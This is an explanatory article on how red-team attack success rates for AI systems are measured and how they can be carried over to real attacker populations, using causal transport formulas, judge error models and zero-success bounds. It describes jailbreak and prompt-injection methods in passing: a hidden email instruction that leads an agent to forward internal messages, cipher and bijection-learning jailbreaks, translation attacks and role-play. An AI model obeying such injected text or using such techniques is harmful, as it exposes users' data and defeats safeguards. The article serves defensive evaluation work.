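# Applying red-team attack success rates to real attackers

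## What an attack success rate measures

Developers of AI systems train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and many add separate filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Red teaming means attacking such a system to find where these safeguards fail. A red team may be the developer's staff, outside specialists, contestants playing for prize money, or programs that write attacks. The team works for the developer or an independent evaluator.

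Most of the attacks in published tests are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets past the model's safeguards, for instance by putting a forbidden request in a story or a cipher. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report released with the model) gives an example of a prompt injection. An email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the owner of the inbox asks an AI agent for a summary, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

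A red team needs only one example to prove that a weakness exists, but evaluators increasingly also report an attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge (a person or another model) counts as having got past the safeguards. A 2% success rate in the test may not hold after release, because the people who attack a released system, the threat population, differ from the red team in skill, goals, effort and numbers. To decide whether the rate applies to them, we first need to know what it measures.

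### Goals, conditions and attackers

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) like a result from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. If we claim that the new treatment is better for patients in general, the 65% is only an estimate of an unknown quantity in a wider population, which statisticians call the estimand. Similarly, an ASR of 0.65 describes one set of prompts, one configuration of the system and one set of verdicts, and any broader claim is an inference.

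To state the estimand, they define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- *s*, the success criteria, which settle whether a given response to a given harmful request counts as undesirable behaviour;
- *D*, a probability distribution over attack goals, each expressed as a harmful request *P*;
- *C*, the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.

For an attacker who sends each request once, as it stands, the estimand is

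α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where L(P) is the system's response. In the test itself, a judge J stands in for the criteria s, and a finite list of requests stands in for the distribution D.

Taken literally, α describes a population of goals. Its definition accounts for attackers only through the conditions, which fix what an attacker knows and can do. It does not include how many attackers there are, how they differ, or how long each keeps trying. Two red teams with the same list of goals can therefore estimate different quantities.

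The difference can be large. For its system card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trains to plant prompt injections. In 40 coding scenarios, without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected text, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5, so the ranking of the two systems reversed along with the size of the numbers. (A filter passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that model accounts for all of Fable 5.1's failures. The rate belongs to the whole system, fallback included.)

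Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker typically doesn't know the target deployment and runs a greater risk of detection with each attempt. These differences are good reason to expect lower success rates from most real attackers, but they aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

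Evaluators also seldom sample their goals from a defined distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, with seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A high ASR on such a list may be weak evidence that a system is unsafe. They add that the rate does reflect how a deployed system behaves in real use if *D* is the distribution of harmful requests that its users actually send. Few published rates use goals drawn that way.

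### Counting attempts or counting goals

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, and some authors define it so. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs (2026)*, a survey, divides successful attacks by total attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies usually report a share of goals instead, and often count a goal as met if any one of several attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

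1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%). The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, even though the attack itself does not improve.

Public contests show the same gap between success per attempt and success per target behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the 13 models. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, but contestants still broke it on 13 of 37 target behaviours. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges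 in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew about 1.8 million attempts and a little over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. Every model in that contest failed at least once on every target behaviour, so the success rate by behaviour was 100%.

An attack success rate can rise simply because each request is tried many times and one success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. For the same model, Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one answer per request and 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks. Repeating the unaltered requests came close to the best jailbreak in the earlier study, though the judges and settings differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Llama 2 7B Chat is also a small model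 that Meta released in 2023, and results for a model this old are no guide to current ones.

The formula fails when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts at half the goals succeed 2% of the time and attempts at the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 400 attempts the share of goals met is 50%, not the 98% the formula predicts. Anthropic's card has a milder example. On a benchmark of prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests, attackers beat Claude Fable 5 with probability 0.6% in one attempt and 6.5% in fifteen, where the formula would give about 8.6%. To account for differences in difficulty, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability and fits the spread of these probabilities from a few attempts per request.

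Extrapolation can work well when the spread is known. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, modelled this spread for open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and used results from up to 100 random variations of each request to predict the success rate at 10,000. But Biroli's model covers only variations drawn independently of one another, so it leaves out adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the system responds.

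*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting successes that took many calls to the target, because each call gives a deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene. A goal-level rate at 200 attempts describes an attacker who can make up to 200 attempts without being stopped.

### Versions of one attack

Even when the target, goals and attempt limit are fixed, "the attack" may be a family of attacks with adjustable settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested bijection learning, which teaches a model a made-up code through examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. They created 36 versions by varying how many letters the code left unchanged and how many examples the model saw, and ran each version on 100 harmful requests.

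Against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the best of the 36 versions succeeded on 81% of requests, and the average was 15.9%. Different versions broke different requests, and together they broke all of them. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on 17% of requests, the average was 2.7%, and all the versions together broke 43%.

The best-version rate applies to an attacker who already knows the right settings, the average rate to one who picks settings blindly, and the combined rate to one patient enough to try them all. Papers on new jailbreaks tend to report the best-version rate. Maple and colleagues want all three published, which would help defenders, but a defender would still need to know something about who is attacking to choose among them.

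### Errors of the judge

So far the judge has been infallible. Real judges miss some successes and flag some failures. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

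In one example, two systems have the same true attack success probability, α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one system's measured attack success rate is 0.46 and the other's is 0.60. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. The systems are equally safe, and their scores differ only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each.

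When successes are rare, even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate the ASR. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The expected ASR is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate, given 50 independent chances per goal, would mark 39.5% of goals as successes even if no response was harmful.

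Two judges can give the same attack very different success rates. In one study, researchers translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small models. A judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the responses as successes. Another judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing the responses were, counted 2.7%. In one batch of 50 responses, 31 just translated the request back into English.

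If both error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). But these error rates vary with the target system and the style of attack. Rates measured on a red team's transcripts may not hold for real attackers' transcripts, so applying the correction to real attackers requires the same extrapolation as applying the ASR itself.

### Four quantities a reader might want

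Someone reading an ASR with deployment in mind could want to know any of four things: the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance that an attacker succeeds, the number of successes, or the expected harm. These can easily diverge. For example, a hypothetical deployment might have 10,000 attackers. 9,900 are casual and make two attempts each, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. The other 100 are persistent and make 200 attempts each, with a 1% chance per attempt. Attempts are independent, and nobody stops after succeeding.

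| Quantity | Value in the example | What a test's ASR leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 0.55% | The real mix of attackers and goals |
| Success per attacker | 1.1% | How long each attacker persists, and whether the system stops them |
| Number of successes | About 220 | How many attempts people make |
| Expected harm | Undetermined | How severe each success is, and whether anyone acts on it |

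A red team resembling the hundred persistent attackers would report a success rate of 1% per attempt, or 87% per attacker. Both figures are correct for that group, but neither matches the deployment as a whole.

An attempt-level ASR most directly estimates success per attempt, but it gives more weight to people who make more attempts. In the example, the persistent 1% of attackers make half of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues likewise suspect that a few skilled contestants had an outsized influence on their results, and they warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployment. If a developer knows the types of attacker and the share of each, reweighting the test results by type can sometimes correct for the mix of attackers.

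Success per attacker refers to the success of a campaign, meaning all the linked attempts one attacker makes towards one goal. A goal-level ASR is the closest measure of this, provided the test allows about as many attempts as real attackers would make and includes anything that would cut a campaign short, such as account suspension.

The number of successful attacks depends on how many are attempted, which an ASR doesn't measure. A test with no successes only puts an upper bound on the rate, and even a small rate can produce many successes over millions of attempts.

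Expected harm is furthest from what a red team measures. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from compliance and considering it together with the likelihood that someone carries out the harmful act. In the invented deployment, if the casual attackers want rude jokes and the persistent ones want working malware, nearly all the harm comes from the hundred persistent attackers. The red team's 87% would then matter more than the 1.1% for the whole population, and the developer would need to know how many persistent attackers there are and what they do with the answers they get.

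## When a rate can be carried to another population of attackers

A 1988 report on a trial of aspirin in male American doctors raised the question of whether aspirin would help other people as much, since the doctors already had very low death rates from heart disease. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, split this into two problems. Generalising means extending the result to the rest of the male American doctors, the population from which the trial drew its participants. Transporting means extending it to people who could never have joined the trial, such as American men who aren't doctors. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) makes the same distinction.

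Applying an attack success rate to real attackers usually raises the transport problem. Developers recruit red-teamers for their skill or take whoever signs up for a contest, and few of the people who later attack the released system were ever in that pool. The red team is the source population, in which the rate was measured, and the real attackers are the target population, to which it would be applied. A result is transportable if the available data are enough to compute it for the target population.

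### Drawing how two populations differ

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the standard theory. In its running example, a researcher runs a randomised trial in Los Angeles and wants to apply the results to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the overall Los Angeles result is wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researcher can weight the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

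Selection diagrams are a way of stating that "if" precisely. They start from an ordinary causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A missing arrow is a claim too, namely that there is no direct effect. For attacks on an AI system, three variables will do:

- *X*, the system together with its safeguards;
- *Z*, the type of attacker, meaning skill, goal and effort;
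- *Y*, whether the attacker's campaign succeeds.

The function y = f(x, z, u) determines *Y*, where *u* stands for all the causes of success that the diagram leaves out. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of success when someone assigns attackers of type *z* to system *x*. The "do" distinguishes assigning people to a system from observing who turns up at it. A red-team exercise is an assignment because the developer gives the system to the testers. An asterisk, as in P*, marks a probability in the target population.

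Pearl and Bareinboim then add selection nodes, written *S*. An arrow from *S* to a variable means that the variable may arise differently in the two populations, either because the function behind it differs or because the omitted causes do. *S* works like a switch between source and target rather than a cause in the usual sense. The missing arrows matter most, because with each one the analyst claims that a variable arises the same way in both populations. An analyst who draws an arrow from *S* to every variable makes no such claim, so nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

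The most convenient diagram for a red team is

S → Z → Y ← X

Here the red team and the real attackers differ in their mix of types, but attackers of a given type do equally well against the system in both settings. The success rate in the target then follows in three steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the overall rate into rates by type, weighted by how common each type is. The second replaces P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z) because no arrow runs from *X* to *Z*, which means the system doesn't change who attacks it. This step fails if attackers seek out the weakest system. The third line drops the asterisk from the success rates because no arrow runs from *S* to *Y* except through *Z*. Once we know the system and the attacker's type, knowing which population the attacker came from doesn't change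 the success rate we expect. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable with this property S-admissible.

The last line is the transport formula. It reweights the red team's success rates for each type to match the mix of types in deployment. Demographers have used the same calculation, called standardisation, for about a century. The diagram adds a way to tell when it is valid.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer sorts attackers into three types and runs 1,000 test campaigns, each by a different attacker.

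| Type | Campaigns that succeed | Share of red team | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Practised | 20% | 30% | 9% |
| Expert | 60% | 60% | 1% |

The red team succeeds in 0.1 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 42.2% of campaigns. With the same success rate for each type of attacker, the deployment figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 60% = 4.2%. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the mix of attackers, since the system is the same in both cases.

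Researchers who extend clinical trials to new patients often reach the same answer by another route, inverse-odds weighting. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, describe the procedure. The analyst puts the trial's participants and a sample of the target population into one dataset, and models the probability that a person with given traits comes from the trial. Each participant then gets a weight equal to the inverse of the odds of being in the trial. (With several treatments, the weight also includes the probability of receiving each one, but here everybody faces the same system.)

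Suppose the developer combines the 1,000 test campaigns with records of 1,000 real ones. Casual attackers ran 100 of the test campaigns and 900 of the real ones, so the odds that a casual campaign came from the test are 1 to 9, and each casual test campaign gets a weight of 9. The weight is 90/300 = 0.3 for practised attackers and 10/600 = 1/60 for experts. The test produced 2 casual successes, 60 practised and 360 expert. Multiplying these by their weights gives 18, 18 and 6, a total of 42 in 1,000, so the estimated success rate for real attackers is 4.2%.

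When attackers fall into three types, weighting gives the same result as the sum above. It becomes useful when type consists of many variables, some of them continuous, that don't fit in a simple table. Both methods require data on the types of attackers in the deployment, but not on whether their attacks succeed. Dahabreh and colleagues count this as an advantage in medicine, where outcome data from outside trials can be expensive or unreliable. It could matter at least as much for attacks, since successful attackers have good reason to hide their success.

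Reweighting has a price in precision. The 4.2% leans heavily on the 100 casual campaigns, of which only two succeeded. About one time in eight, a test like this would see no casual successes at all, and the estimate would drop to roughly 2.4%. With four casual successes it would be 6%. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would carry the same information, is

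(Σw)² / Σw²,

where *w* is the weight of each campaign. For this test it gives about 123. The developer paid for 1,000 campaigns, 600 of them by experts, and learned about as much about the average deployment attacker as 123 evenly weighted campaigns would have shown. A red team with more casual attackers would have estimated this particular number better, and probably more cheaply.

Webster-Clark and colleagues show a similar loss in a real trial, which compared two chemotherapy regimens for breast cancer between 2002 and 2010. They carried its result to 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. About 26% of the trial's patients were 60 or older, compared with 60% of the target population. In the trial, the risk of death within six years was 1.3 percentage points higher on one regimen than on the other, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.2. After weighting, the difference was 2.4 points,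 with an interval from −0.3 to 5.5, which is more than 50% wider. They also had to coarsen their data first. More than half of the trial's patients had no recorded result for one important tumour marker, so they combined "negative" and "unknown" into a single category in both datasets. A developer would have to do the same kind of work, since a red team's CVs and a deployment's account records describe people in different terms.

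### What the formula takes for granted

The 4.2% is only as good as the assumptions that went into the diagram. The most demanding is that type captures every difference between the populations that matters for success. Dahabreh and colleagues call the equivalent assumption for trials strong and untestable, and say that analysts have to judge it from knowledge of the subject. (Outcomes from the target, if they ever arrive, can help to check it.)

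Developers can't observe skill directly, so they would sort attackers by some stand-in for it. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can go wrong by replacing age with language proficiency in the Los Angeles example. Proficiency doesn't affect how the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which nobody recorded. Suppose proficiency differs between Los Angeles and New York. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers just learn languages younger, the unadjusted Los Angeles result is right for New York, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong. If the ages differ, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The same data fit both explanations, so deciding whether to use the unadjusted result requires knowing why proficiency differs.

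The equivalent for attackers might be how technical a prompt looks. In a red team, technical prompts may come mainly from experts, but after release many could come from people who pasted them from a forum. The red team's success rate for technical prompts would then not carry over, because a different mix of people would be sending them.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. The goal was to estimate the model's accuracy, as an F1 score between 0 and 1, on new data without knowing who had actually left. When the simulated population really changed, with more inactive users, reweighting cut the average error of the estimate from 0.12 to 0.01. The paper then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half the users,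 whatever they had really done, and reweighting raised the error from 0.09 to 0.16. The data showed a fall in activity in both cases. A developer who sees more "casual" attackers in the logs than in the red team likewise needs to know whether the attackers themselves differ or were only classified differently.

Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that every type of attacker in the target population also appears in the test:

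P(z) > 0 whenever P*(z) > 0.

The red team must include every type of attacker that the deployed system faces. It may also include types that never attack the system, which get a weight of zero. If the red team in the example had contained no casual attackers, the developer would have had no success rate for 90% of the deployment. Having very few attackers of a type in the test is nearly as bad, because a few campaigns then get very large weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which applies similar methods to the evaluation of language models, therefore also requires the average squared weight to be finite.

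Defining attacker types by more traits makes it more plausible that attackers of one type are alike in both populations, but it also makes overlap, the condition that the test contains all the types, less likely to hold. Three levels each of skill, goal and effort give 27 types, so 1,000 campaigns leave an average of 37 for each. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) describe two common responses when overlap fails, which are to restrict the target population, for instance by reporting a rate only for attackers below expert level, or to drop some of the traits that define a type. They consider neither ideal and propose filling the gap with a simulation model. In a red-team test, an automated attacker could stand in for an expert whom nobody could hire, but its success rate would be only an assumption about how often experts succeed.

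Several red teams may also together cover more types of attacker than any one of them does. Paid novices could supply the success rate for casual attackers and a specialist firm the rate for experts, provided that both attack the same system and the same judge scores both. Averaging the teams' overall rates would not help. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complained that conventional pooling of studies amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

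The system has to stay the same as well. A developer who adds a filter after the test has changed *X*, and the old success rates describe a system that is no longer in use. Assuming that experts keep a fixed advantage over novices doesn't solve this, because the advantage depends on the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and the attackers were programs, so the exact relationship may not hold for people attacking current systems. Still, a new release could plausibly stop one type of attacker almost completely and barely slow another.

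"Success" must also mean the same thing in the test and the deployment. If the test counts any compliant answer but the developer cares about usable instructions for a weapon, reweighting will accurately estimate the wrong quantity. The judge's error rates have to match as well, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues gave.

Finally, the formula assumes that one attacker's campaign doesn't affect another's. Medical researchers call this no interference, and vaccines are the usual exception, since one person's vaccination protects others. Jailbreaks can also be an exception, since attackers can copy each other's methods. In the invented example, suppose an expert publishes a method that works 60% of the time, and 5% of casual attackers copy it. The success rate among casual attackers rises from 2% to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%, and the overall rate rises from 4.2% to 6.8%, even though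 no attacker has become more skilled and the mix of types hasn't changed. The red team's 2% was correct for casual attackers working alone, as they probably do in a test, but in deployment some casual attackers read what experts post.

### When the same type succeeds at a different rate

In the diagram for copied jailbreaks, *S* has an arrow straight to success:

Z → Y ← X, with S → Y

Success rates by type now differ between the populations, and reweighting by type can't correct for the difference. The same happens when *S* points to an unmeasured cause of success, such as access to a leaked system prompt. If the developer can measure that cause in both populations, they can add it to *Z*, and reweighting may work again. Otherwise the red team's results don't determine the rate in deployment.

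We should expect such an arrow in most red-team exercises, because a test changes the attacker's situation. Dahabreh and colleagues' conditions for trials require that taking part in the study has no effect of its own, which is rarely true of a red team. In the prompt-injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Outside a contest, they would have had to find this out for themselves. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable if real attackers differ only in having less information. But the bound doesn't cover real attackers who are more skilled than the contestants, or who can adapt over several turns, which the contest didn't allow.

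Even the wording of the testers' instructions can affect the success rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacking model then used each version to make 100 attacks against each of five open-weight targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Short and long instructions led to more successes than medium-length ones. Success rates tended to be higher when instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm.

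The attacker was the same model throughout, so its skill can't explain these differences. Some of the variation came from asking for different harms, which is part of the attacker's goal and so of its type. The instructions' length, examples and definitions change only how the task is presented. These properties largely came with the five original texts, though, so it is hard to tell which of them affected success. The transport problem arises because the instructions as a whole affect success and real attackers don't receive any. The developer therefore has no deployment instructions to reweight the results to match.

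In the social sciences, results often differ between populations even after adjusting for measured traits. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. It predicts each site's result from another's, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in participants' traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

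Jin and colleagues found that, on their standardised measures, the unexplained difference between sites was usually smaller than the difference in observed traits, so the observed difference could serve as a rough ceiling on the unexplained one. They warn against applying this ceiling to cases like red teaming. Their sites were trying to match one another and differed through many small accidents. They say the pattern may not hold when the recruitment strategy changes, and a developer who hires security specialists to stand in for the general public has changed it drastically.

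If *S* points to success, the developer's remaining option is to record successes in the deployment. In the simplest case, the developer can then read the rate directly from the logs and no longer needs the red team to estimate it. But the logs can be misleading if a hidden trait affects both which system people attack and how well they do. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that in this case even a perfect experiment and perfect logs may not be enough to determine the rate.

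An example illustrates the proof. Suppose a company runs two versions of a system, A and B. Half of all attackers are A-people and half are B-people, but nobody records which is which. In the red team, the company assigns versions at random, and attackers succeed only against the version that doesn't match them, so the success rate is 50% on both. After release, A-people go to version A and B-people to version B, and the logs show that they all succeed. Now the company plans to retire version A and move everyone to B. The B-people will still succeed, but the logs don't show how A-people would do against version B, because none have faced it in deployment. The red-team results can't fill this gap, because matching has a different effect there. The new success rate would be 100% if all the A-people succeed and 50% if they all fail. Both rates are consistent with everything the company has observed,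 and it couldn't rule out either one by collecting more data of the same kinds.

In the same paper, Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or shows that none exists. The algorithm is complete, so if it finds no formula, the assumptions are too weak to give one. It can't check whether the diagram is right.

### When attackers respond to the system

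So far *Z* has been something attackers bring with them. Their technique is different, because people choose it partly by finding out what works. If *Z* stands for technique, the diagram gains an arrow from the system to *Z*:

X → Z → Y, with X → Y and S → Z

Pearl and Bareinboim use this pattern for a medical problem. A drug acts partly by changing a biomarker such as cholesterol, and the biomarker responds differently in the new population. The share of people at each level of the biomarker then depends on the drug. For attackers, the share using each technique depends on the system, and the formula becomes

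P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

The red team can supply the success rate of each technique. The other term, P*(z | x), is how often real attackers use each technique against this system. Nobody knows it before release, because no real attacker has faced the system yet. Estimating it from logs also assumes that no hidden trait affects both the choice of system and the choice of technique.

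Forecasts based on the obvious substitute, logs from the previous version, can be badly wrong. In another invented case, 70% of attackers on the old system use role-play and 30% use ciphers. The new version resists role-play much better, so role-play now works 1% of the time, while ciphers work 30% of the time. With the old shares, the developer would forecast a success rate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%. But the improvement itself makes this forecast too low, because attackers notice that role-play has stopped working and some switch to ciphers. If half of the role-players switch, the shares become 35% role-play and 65% ciphers, and the success rate is about 19.9%.

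The formula also assumes that a technique works equally well for everyone who tries it, which is doubtful, since experts probably write better ciphers than novices do. A developer can relax this assumption by keeping both variables, attacker type and technique, which also suggests a way around the missing term. If each type of attacker adapts to the system during the test just as the same type would after release, the test's success rate for experts already includes the effect of experts switching techniques, and reweighting by type alone is enough. This works only if the test lets people adapt, with realistic feedback and enough time. A fixed list of attacks doesn't meet this condition because it can't change in response to a new safeguard.

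Effort depends partly on an attacker's type, since some people are more persistent than others whatever they attack. But it may also depend on *X*, because people may give up sooner on a system that keeps refusing them or try harder against a famous target. If so, the developer risks the same error by estimating attackers' hours from records of an earlier system.

### When a low average hides the harm

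Suppose that everything holds and the 4.2% from the worked example is exactly right. It still leaves out how severe each success is. If h(z) is the average harm from one success by an attacker of type *z*, the expected harm per campaign is

Σ_z P*(z) P(y | do(x), z) h(z).

In the same invented example, suppose a successful attack does 1 unit of harm if the attacker is casual, 10 if practised and 1,000 if expert. In 1,000 campaigns, casual and practised attackers succeed 18 times each and experts 6 times. Casual attackers therefore cause 18 units of harm, practised attackers 180 and experts 6,000. Experts make up 1% of attackers and account for a seventh of successes, but they cause about 97% of the harm.

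The average can then change in ways that barely reflect safety. A new filter that halves casual attackers' success rate lowers the average from 4.2% to 3.3% but reduces harm by less than 0.2%. A change that lets experts succeed 90% of the time instead of 60% raises the average only to 4.5% but increases harm by nearly half. A new version with both changes would have a lower average than the old one and cause much more harm, so a developer who compared the two by their reweighted rates would choose the wrong one.

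The red team's 600 expert campaigns are enough to measure the expert success rate to within about four percentage points, but the share of experts among real attackers is unknown. If that share were 2% instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer casual attackers, the average success rate would rise only from 4.2% to 4.8%, but the expected harm would almost double. A sample of 1,000 real campaigns would give the developer only ten or twenty expert campaigns for distinguishing between the two shares, assuming it could recognise them.

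## What a small test says about rare successes in a large deployment

A red team that attacks a well-defended system may record no successes. Reweighting can't help then, because every type of attacker has a measured success rate of zero. Real attackers may still succeed, since together they make far more attempts than the red team did. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much a test with no successes can establish. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the rare successes from attempts that failed.

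### No successes in 520 attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)^n.

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system complied with 1% of such prompts, only 0.5% of 520-prompt runs would have no successful attacks, so a run with none is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the system complied with 0.1%, 59.4% of runs would have none, so such a run is hardly any evidence against that rate.

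To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut called the rule of three. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, and if none of them succeeded, the bound would be 0.14%.

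After a clean run of 520, a million real attacks could still produce about 5,700 successes, or none at all.

### Rates too low to test

A developer may want to claim more than an upper bound, for instance that new safeguards have halved the success rate. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses, a risky rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is 0.5 if the acceptable rate is half the risky one. A clean run multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by

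Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

With 520 prompts, a risky rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the risky one a probability of 44%. The clean run barely changes their mind because it was likely under both hypotheses.

Shrinking the odds to a fraction τ of their former value takes approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

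prompts. The number grows in proportion as the rate falls. Kaur gives these figures for *r* = 0.5:

| Risky rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe system would do a hundred times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then a test with no successful attacks has to cut the odds that the system is unsafe a hundredfold to justify release.

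If a developer can run at most *N* independent trials, rearranging the formula shows that the lowest rate for which a clean run provides the required evidence is about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With 100,000 trials, that is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, even if the developer only wants to halve the odds. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because the true rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

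Whether a test can detect rare successes depends on the number of trials, and 100,000 is only an assumption about how many developers can run. It also depends on what the judge counts as a success. If partial help counts, the success rate will be higher and a smaller test can detect it, but the developer then learns how often the model gives partial help, not how often it gives complete instructions.

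A single success can also be weak evidence about the success rate. If the risky rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one success in 520 attempts multiplies the odds that the true rate is the risky one by only 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one success in 520 favours the acceptable rate, because the risky rate would produce about five on average. A single success does prove that the system can produce the harmful output, and no number of failures could disprove that.

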